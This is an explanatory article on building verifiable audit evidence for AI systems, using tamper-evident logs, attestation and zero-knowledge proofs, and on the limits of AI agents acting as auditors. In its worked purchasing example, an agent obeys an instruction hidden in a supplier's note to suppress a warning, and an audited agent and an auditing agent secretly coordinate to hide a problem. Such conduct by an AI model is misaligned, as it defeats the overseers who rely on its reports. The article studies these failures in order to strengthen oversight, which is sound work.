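1. An applicant from group A scored 0.71 and advanced.
2. An applicant from group B scored 0.64 and advanced.
3. An applicant from group B scored 0.58 and was unsuccessful.
4. An applicant from group A scored 0.49 and was unsuccessful.

An administrator can change the outcome in record 3 of an ordinary four-line log, and nothing in the saved file will show the change. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited, deleted and reordered records at ten places in a log of 10,000 simulated actions by an AI agent. With an ordinary log, their checking program found none of these changes because it had nothing to compare the records with.

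A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint for comparison. The same file always has the same fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32-byte fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one.

In a *hash chain*, each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it. If the administrator changes record 3, that record's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 4. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten places. It missed them at the last record in the log, because no later record holds that record's fingerprint.

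But that result assumes that the administrator doesn't update the later fingerprints. An administrator who changed record 3 could put its new fingerprint in record 4 and continue to the end of the log, leaving the chain consistent. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents, an auditor can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested two internally consistent versions of the same log, and checking the chain alone never revealed that they differed.

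### A Merkle tree with four records

If the auditor keeps the chain's last fingerprint herself, she can check record 3 against it only if she also has every later record, including data about applicants unrelated to her question. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs until only one, the *root*, remains.

Real fingerprints are too long to work with by hand, so suppose that the four records have the fingerprints 27, 64, 15 and 82. To combine two of them, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits:

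| Fingerprints combined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 2 | 3 × 27 + 7 × 64 = 529 | 29 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 3 × 15 + 7 × 82 = 619 | 19 |
| Both pairs (the root) | 3 × 29 + 7 × 19 = 220 | 20 |

The employer gives the auditor the root, 20. When she later asks for record 3, the employer sends it with an *inclusion proof* made up of two fingerprints, 82 for record 4 and 29 for records 1 and 2 together. She calculates record 3's fingerprint, 15, and combines it with 82 to get 19. She then combines 29 with 19 to get 20. This matches the root, so she can tell that record 3 has not changed since the employer gave her the root, without learning anything about the other three applicants.

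Suppose the administrator changes record 3 to show that the applicant advanced, and the altered record has the fingerprint 46. Combining 46 with 82 gives 12, because 3 × 46 + 7 × 82 = 712. Combining 29 with 12 gives 71, because 3 × 29 + 7 × 12 = 171. The auditor expected 20, so she knows something has changed.

With such a simple rule, the employer could still cheat by claiming that record 4 has the fingerprint 83. Combining 46 with 83 gives 19, which leads to the same root of 20. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows how to find a false fingerprint that leads to the right root.

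Inclusion proofs stay short because doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to each proof. For 800 applicants, a proof contains ten fingerprints, or 320 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by the computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes.

### Lodging the root with a witness

The root protects the records only if the employer can't replace it, so the employer gives it to an outside *witness*. The auditor can be the witness, but a regulator would be better, because then the employer and the auditor could not collude to rewrite the log. When Bindschaedler and colleagues stored roots outside the system, they detected every rewritten version of the log.

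The employer deposits a new root as the log grows. With each new root, it can supply a *consistency proof*, which shows that the new log contains the old one unchanged. This method already works on a very large scale in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

A witness cannot reveal changes made before the employer lodges the root. If the employer lodges it at midnight, an administrator has until then to alter a record from that morning. Lodging roots more often shortens this period but may cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, as their witness. They estimated that lodging a root after every 100 records would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a secondary network and about $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. Both figures depend on the fees they assumed.

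They think a blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed on a neutral witness. An employer and its auditor already have a contract and can name a regulator or a commercial timestamping service as the witness in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against these alternatives, so their results are not a reason to pay for a blockchain.

A permanent log may conflict with the duty to delete applicants' personal data. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the details and calculates the chain from their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its check after the operator erases the details at the end of the retention period. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that such erasure may not satisfy privacy law, depending on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can identify someone. The auditor cannot recalculate anything from the erased details, so she should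 finish her work before they are deleted.

### Signatures and remote attestation

A *digital signature* shows who wrote a record, which a witnessed root does not. The writer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the hiring tool's vendor signs each score before sending it, the employer cannot change 0.58 to 0.62 without invalidating the signature, and the vendor cannot plausibly deny having sent 0.58 unless somebody stole its key. However, the vendor can still sign a score that its model never produced.

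*Remote attestation* makes this kind of fabrication much harder. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an *enclave*, that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider can then check which program ran.

Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander, in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe how an auditor would check records from an attested AI agent:

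1. She compares the processor's signed statement with the published fingerprint of the approved code and settings.
2. She confirms that only this code could have used the key that signed the records.
3. She checks each record's signature and inclusion proof, and the consistency of successive roots.
4. She repeats the checks with tools that don't share the agent's model or software.

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code works properly. If the approved program has a bug that drops records, the auditor will receive an authentic log with records missing. She also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has compromised the enclave.

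### Whose tampering each record exposes

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to whose tampering an auditor could detect. In the hiring example, the *system* is the tool, the *operator* is the employer and the *provider* is the vendor.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that an auditor can detect | What can still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of its actions | None | Tampering by anyone |
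| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | The system editing or omitting its own records | Changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log with witnessed roots | Also changes by the operator, host or provider after the root is lodged | Records the provider fabricated beforehand |
| 3 | Records produced by attested code | Also fabrication by the provider beforehand | An attack on the attestation hardware |

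A hash chain without a witness belongs with ordinary logs at grade 1, because whoever controls the whole chain can rebuild it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that an operator's own append-only log still requires outsiders to trust the operator. A signature without a witness doesn't help much either if the person rewriting the log has the signing key.

Grade 1 also assumes that the system under audit can't reach the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an AI agent's records. A hash chain kept by the software running the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

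The grade for a whole audit is that of the weakest record on which the auditor's opinion depends. Suppose that 800 hiring decisions have attested records, but the auditor relies on an ordinary spreadsheet to establish that there were only 800. Her evidence has grade 1. (The paper has separate scales for who controls the auditor and for the components that auditor and auditee share.)

Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest at least grade 2 for high-risk systems and grade 3 for safety-critical ones. Their numerical model barely supports the higher requirement. Grades 2 and 3 perform identically in it because none of the four kinds of fault they modelled involves fabricated records. If they add fabrication, grade 2 does not protect against it, but that follows from how they define the grades. An auditor deciding whether to demand attestation therefore has to judge how likely the provider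 is to fabricate records.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* can be used even if a vendor refuses to show its model to an auditor and the auditor is unwilling to trust a chip manufacturer. It lets a *prover* convince a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the vendor could prove that a model with a particular fingerprint gives an applicant a score of 0.58, while keeping the model secret.

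The prover rewrites the model's calculation as a series of additions and multiplications, using lookup tables for steps that don't fit this form. It then encodes all the intermediate values in polynomials that satisfy certain equations only if every step is correct. The verifier tests these equations at a few random points.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and the verifier chooses from about 10^76. A false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The prover also mixes in random values so that the points reveal nothing about the model. Most practical systems use a hash function to choose the points, so the prover can send a single file that anyone can check later.

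*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, software that organises such proofs into an audit procedure. It handles setup, key exchange, proof and verification, and works with different proof programs. In the paper's example, a bank must show that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank commits to the model by publishing a fingerprint of it, and a Merkle root identifies the approved set of inputs. Each proof covers both, so the bank can't substitute another model or an unapproved input.

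They measured how long the proofs took on a desktop-class computer:

| Model | Proof program | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, predicting income | ezkl | 110 | 0.61 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Logistic regression, predicting income | snarkjs | 110 | 0.41 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Small neural network, assessing credit | ezkl | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
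| Five image-recognition networks | ezkl | 415,000 to 3.5 million | About 7.8 seconds | Not reported |

The logistic regression takes 4.7 millionths of a second to run without a proof, and proving its output takes roughly 90,000 to 130,000 times as long. Even so, proofs are practical for a yearly audit of a small model. If the hiring tool were a logistic regression of this size, the vendor could prove all 800 scores in about eight minutes with ezkl, and the auditor could check them in about two.

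Larger models are more difficult. The five image networks took almost the same time because ezkl padded all their calculations to the same length, but a model too large to fit within that length needs a longer calculation. Scaramuzza and colleagues also ran each network only once. Even the largest of the five is tiny compared with a modern chatbot, which can have many billions of parameters.

A vendor can save time by proving only a random sample of outputs and protecting the others with a hash chain. Suppose it secretly used another model for 40 of the 800 applicants. If the auditor waits until the vendor has committed to all the scores, then picks 80 applicants at random and demands proofs for them, she has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of the 40. Enclaves are faster still, but the auditor must trust the hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite tests in which calculations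 took at most about twice as long inside an enclave.

The proofs apply to a rounded version of the model, which can introduce a relative error of up to about 0.1 percent. In a hiring tool with a cut-off of 0.60, a score of 0.5997 might become 0.6003 and cross the cut-off, so the auditor should pay particular attention to applicants near it.

A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only the model the vendor committed to, which may not be the one employers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity" gap and recommend attestation of the running service to close it. Without attestation, a vendor can show an auditor better answers than it gives its users and prove that the committed model produced every answer the auditor saw.

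### Unaltered records that still mislead

A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it, and its *coverage* is how much of what happened it includes. A signature, a Merkle root and a proof that the impact ratio is 0.83 would all be valid for the employer's export of 760 applicants. None of them would reveal the 40 missing applicants, because the employer left them out before anyone calculated a fingerprint.

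Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with measurements by Certisyn, a company that runs systems for verifying records. Certisyn monitored 3,413 public web addresses and made 4,734 observations. Its software stopped reading any page after 8 mebibytes (8,388,608 bytes), and 74 readings were exactly that long. Certisyn excluded these and eight others because they might be incomplete. The fingerprint of a truncated reading is correct, and a signature on it would be genuine, but both cover only the part of the page the software read.

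Certisyn also found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between observations. Of these, 294 still had the same number of bytes, as can happen when a page replaces one date with another. A monitor that recorded only length would have missed almost 99 percent of the changes, even if its records had been signed and witnessed.

As a remedy, Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Certisyn's proposal that every important record carry a statement of what it covers. For the hiring export, the statement might contain:

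- *Completion:* the export ran to the end without an error.
- *Population:* all 800 applications received between January and June.
- *Exclusions:* 40 applications with incomplete files, all from unsuccessful applicants in group B.

The auditor could then question the exclusions, ask for the files and calculate the ratio of 0.75. If a record has no coverage statement, she may draw conclusions only about what it contains. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep coverage separate from the evidence grade, because an attested record can be incomplete and a complete one can be easy to alter. They want the audit report to give the share of important records that have a coverage statement.

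Certisyn has a commercial interest in coverage statements and has declared to an internet standards body that it owns part of a draft standard for them (Certisyn, 2026). The examples are still convincing, since it is easy to see why a reading that stops at a limit may be incomplete. But they come from monitoring web pages and don't show how often audit logs have the same problem.

The employer writes the coverage statement, so it can also falsely claim that nothing is missing. Zhao proves that the auditee's own records can't show whether the claim is true. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its AI agent sent, and the agent's log contains two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and never logged it. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must answer "undecidable".

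If the company's mail server lists three emails from the agent, and a complete record of approvals covers only two, she can reject the claim, because one proven exception is enough. To accept the claim, she needs evidence that would have revealed any email missing from the log, such as records from a server that every email must pass through. She should compare the log and the server's records in both directions, since a log entry without a matching email would also be a problem. For the hiring export, the job board's list of applicants serves the same purpose.

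### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it also doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident, so a hiring tool could apparently comply with an ordinary log that the employer's administrators can rewrite.

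The requirement, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, applies to hiring tools from December 2, 2027. Technical standards may specify the details before then. By September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires audit records of AI agents to be tamper-evident, but it has no legal force.

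Before the standards are ready, employers can use the contract for a hiring tool to require the vendor to sign every score, deposit the log's root hash with a named third party each day, and attach a coverage statement to every export.

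## When the auditor is itself an AI system

AI agents now both collect and judge audit evidence. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that search a company's code for security flaws and choose which parts to follow up. The agents' findings can block or delay a change to the software.

An AI agent could audit the invented hiring tool in a similar way, by exporting the applicant records, recalculating the impact ratio and judging whether the employer had good reasons for leaving files out. To separate the roles, an audit firm might have one agent collect the evidence and another judge it. But if both run on the same language model, the judging agent may accept the collecting agent's mistakes because it would have made them too. Similarly, a tester who rereads her own work may miss errors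 that come from her own mistaken beliefs.

### How often two agents miss the same fault

An auditing agent helps only if it catches faults that the company's own agent missed. Suppose that each agent misses a share *p* of all faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander, in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the probability that both miss the same fault. With equal miss rates it is

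*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0 the agents miss faults independently, and at 1 they miss exactly the same ones. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each agent misses 10 percent of them:

| Correlation | Faults the company's agent misses | Faults that both agents miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 100 | About 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

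Each agent is equally good in all three cases, so the audit firm can't discover the problem by testing them separately. It has to compare which faults each one misses.

Correlation also limits what a panel of agents can add. If *n* agents pool their opinions, the effective number of independent opinions is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine agents with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent opinions. Ninety agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent opinions, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3.

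### Nine judges, about two opinions

Ghanem and Al-Bander worked backwards to the figure of 0.44 from a result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven companies as judges. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human answer.

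The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and they were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0 percent of the sentence pairs. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, so the other eight added almost nothing. On RewardBench, the best judge scored 95.5 percent and the panel 92.7 percent. But an auditor would need to know the right answers to identify the best judge, in which case she might not need a panel.

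An auditor who treats agreement among nine models as near proof would also be badly overconfident. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of these, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent.

People also disagree on some of the sentence pairs, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was only 2.67 even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed. The panel also included older models, such as GPT-4o, and judging sentences is a simpler task than auditing a company.

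### Errors shared across companies

An audit firm might reduce the correlation only slightly by using a model from a different company. In Kohli's main test, pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

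In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found shared errors in a larger comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between models that were individually more accurate. Using a more accurate model may therefore make an auditing agent less independent of a system that runs on another accurate model.

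Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, since a person who underrates an applicant makes every model that rates the applicant correctly look too generous. Even so, an agent that audits a hiring tool's rejections may find them reasonable because its own model would have rejected the same people.

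*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem, because the paper measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

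Different builders may make the same mistakes because some problems are hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, all written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. AI companies also train their models on much of the same public text, which is another reason their models may make the same mistakes.

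An AI judge that shares a mistake with the system it is marking will count that mistake as a correct answer, and this can distort scores enough to reverse a ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Across nine judges, models received higher marks when their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

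### Models that favour their own answers

A model may also rate an answer too highly because it wrote that answer. This matters if an employer uses a language model to draft its reasons for excluding applicants, and an auditing agent that runs on the same model decides whether those reasons are good enough.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each question. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. This separates favouritism from quality, since a good answer should rank highly with every judge.

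All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models did not know which of them had written which answer, and telling them slightly reduced the effect. They therefore seem to favour a familiar style or way of reasoning, and hiding names from an auditing agent would not make it impartial. The doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so a model may sometimes have been right about its answer and the other seven wrong.

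Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers of nearly equal quality and counted how often a model chose its own, after allowing for its general preferences. Of the 20 models they analysed, several of the most capable could tell good answers from bad ones but still clearly preferred their own. The method relies on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers are equally good, so those models' preferences may affect the result. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge images as well as text and found that every one favoured its own output.

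Because the size of the bias varies so much between models, an audit firm should measure it in the model it intends to use. The firm can't rely on detailed criteria to remove the bias. Yang and colleagues reduced it by 31.5 percent on average by having models compare answers on one quality at a time, but Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias whether or not the judges had a list of five criteria.

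### Three grades, with the lowest counting

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that an audit report state how independent the audit was, using three grades from 0 to 3. One is the evidence grade, which depends on whose tampering an auditor could detect. The other two cover who controls the auditor and which components it shares with the system under audit:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system |
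|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud provider. The model, its vendor and the tools are different |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has an enforceable right of access | No component that learned from data, and no route to the records |

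The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the auditee's own model on the system's account of itself, the audit gets 0 despite the regulator's involvement. The argument for this rule is that an auditee who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness. An auditor it controls will sign anything, an agent with the same blind spots as the audited system will overlook the fault, and false records can support any conclusion.

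If a vendor won't disclose which model its system uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of agents that mostly ran on an undisclosed OpenAI research model, so evidence that only GPT-5.6 Sol read would get at most 1.

The disclosure must cover what is actually running. Lupo and colleagues warn that a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, so an agent that passed its tests in March may be running on a different model in April. When a model change becomes known, their software discards the old model's test results and marks the agent's status as inconclusive until new results arrive. The software could update the status in about a millisecond, but they did not test how well the agent found security flaws.

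To reach grade 3, an auditor can run the important checks with a program that follows fixed rules. In the hiring example, a short script could compare the job board's list of applicants with the employer's export. The script contains no language model, so it can't share a model's blind spots with the hiring tool. But if it reads only the export, it will count the same 760 applicants as everyone else, so grade 3 also requires a separate route to the data.

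### A worked example with a purchasing agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imagined AI agent that checks a company's purchases. It compares each invoice with the order and the delivery receipt and flags any mismatch. They consider four faults that the agent fails to report:

- A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent obeys it by suppressing a warning.
- Someone submits an invoice twice with different payment details.
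- An employee rewrites the log afterwards.
- The purchasing agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate to hide a problem.

The next table gives the probability that each audit finds and reports each fault. These probabilities follow from numbers the researchers chose, not from tests of real agents.

| Audit | Grades for control, components and evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
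|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, auditee's model, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, auditee's model, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models and a rule-based checker, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different models and a rule-based checker, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
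| Regulator's auditor, different models and a rule-based checker, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 5.9 percent figure comes from two assumptions about the internal audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 percent of the purchasing agent's misses have a cause that also affects any other agent on the same model, so the auditing agent is certain to miss those faults too. It catches nearly all of the remaining tenth, or 9.9 percent of the total. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60 percent of what its agent finds, and 0.6 × 9.9 percent is 5.9 percent. The team finds nothing in the other two cases because the researchers assume that ordinary logs contain no evidence of those faults.

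The calculation for the outside firm with different models assumes that 5 percent of misses have a common cause and that the firm reports 90 percent of what it finds. Under these assumptions, the firm's agent catches 85.9 percent of hidden instructions, and the firm reports 77.3 percent of them (0.9 × 85.9 percent). This is the lowest of the firm's four results, which matters if a dishonest person can choose which fault to commit.

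The table suggests that changing the model can help more than changing the auditor. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model has a worst case of 8.9 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for an internal team that uses different models and attested records. But the calculation leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves. It also doesn't count false alarms, so an agent that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score.

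### Which results survive other assumptions

Ghanem and Al-Bander repeated the calculation with different numbers. The internal audit's 5.9 percent varied between 2.0 and 15.7 percent. The outside firm's 77.3 percent was less stable because it depends on a common-cause share of 5 percent, the top of the range that an engineering standard gives for deliberately varied electronic equipment. Ghanem and Al-Bander had estimated a share of 46 percent from Kohli's panel, and a rule-based checker doesn't help an agent notice a hidden instruction. With a share of 46 percent for hidden instructions and secret coordination, the outside firm's worst case falls to 45.8 percent.

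The large gap between the two audits remains, because the internal team's worst case is zero under any of these numbers. This would change only if ordinary logs could reveal a rewritten log or secret coordination. Changing the model also still helps, since the internal team's worst case with different models is still 30.6 percent.

The lowest-grade rule did less well. Across all 64 combinations of grades, it gave an audit more credit than its worst case deserved 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for averaging the grades and 16 percent for multiplying them. Multiplying gave too little credit more often than the lowest-grade rule did. In one variation, operators reviewing their own system reported a fifth of the faults they caught instead of none, and averaging then ranked the audits better than the lowest-grade rule did.

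A single grade also hides large differences between audits, so readers of an audit report should look at all three grades. Audits with a grade of 1 have worst cases ranging from 0 to 51.6 percent. An audit that just meets the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, a 2 on every scale, has a worst case of 45.8 percent. The internal team with different models fails that minimum because of who controls it, yet its worst case is better, at 51.6 percent.

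### Whether more agents can catch the remaining faults

If every agent built on a given model misses the same faults, adding more of those agents cannot catch them. Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred a correlation from Kohli's panel which, in their statistical model, implies that 4.6 percent of all faults escape a panel of any size. Taiko Toeda, who reproduced their calculations from the published code, objected that correlations between pairs of agents do not establish this minimum.

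The correlation might come from differences in difficulty. Hard faults would then be likely to escape each agent, but none would be certain to escape all of them. Toeda's objection led to a comparison of two explanations with the same miss rate and the same correlation:

| Number of agents | Faults missed by all, if some defeat every agent | Faults missed by all, if faults only vary in difficulty |
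|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.9% |

The explanations can be told apart only with three or more agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander now treat 4.6 percent as the highest floor the correlation allows, not as an estimate.

Kohli's results allow a rough check that is in neither paper. The nine judges were wrong on 32.5 percent of the sentence pairs on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. If every judge failed on certain pairs and the other pairs were equally difficult, all nine should have been wrong together on about 16 percent of pairs and right together on about 12 percent. If pairs only varied in difficulty, using the same type of curve as in the comparison above, all nine should have been wrong together on about 5 percent. They were all wrong on 5.1 percent and all right on 29 percent, which matches the second explanation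 and not the first.

For models from different companies, then, extra agents may be more useful than "two effective votes" suggests, if someone investigates every concern that any of them raises. A majority vote would discard a correct objection raised by only one agent, but investigating every concern means more false alarms. The check did not cover copies of a single model, and an instruction that deceives one copy may well deceive them all.

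### The person who signs

Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI agents gather evidence and suggest findings at any grade, but require that a named person issue the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. They report that British and American audit regulators expect the same when accountants use generative AI. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of US-listed companies, stresses that people must still supervise what these tools produce.

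Automated audit tools are hard to supervise if nobody knows how well they work. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found in 2025 that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. Existing rules on independence deal mainly with who controls the auditor. Neither New York's hiring law nor the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems mentions shared models. A British government toolkit of September 2026 calls for testers who are "independent from the AI project team" but does not specify how independent they must be.

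Signing an audit makes a person responsible for it but doesn't improve it if that person has read only the agent's summary. Human reviewers miss many errors and can adopt the opinions of the people whose work they review, and there is little reason to expect them to be more resistant to a fluent report from a machine. The signatory should be able to open the original records and repeat some of the checks without the agent, and should start with cases where different models disagree. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the majority was right only 63 percent of the time when any judge dissented.

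She can also test how far to rely on a second agent's agreement by planting faults. Suppose her firm adds 500 false invoices to a test copy of the company's records, and the purchasing agent and the auditing agent each miss 50. If they both miss only about five of the same invoices, their errors are close to independent. If they both miss 25 of the same invoices, the correlation is about 0.44, and the auditing agent catches only half of what the purchasing agent misses. She should include genuine invoices in the same test, because an agent that flags those too will raise more alarms than she can check.
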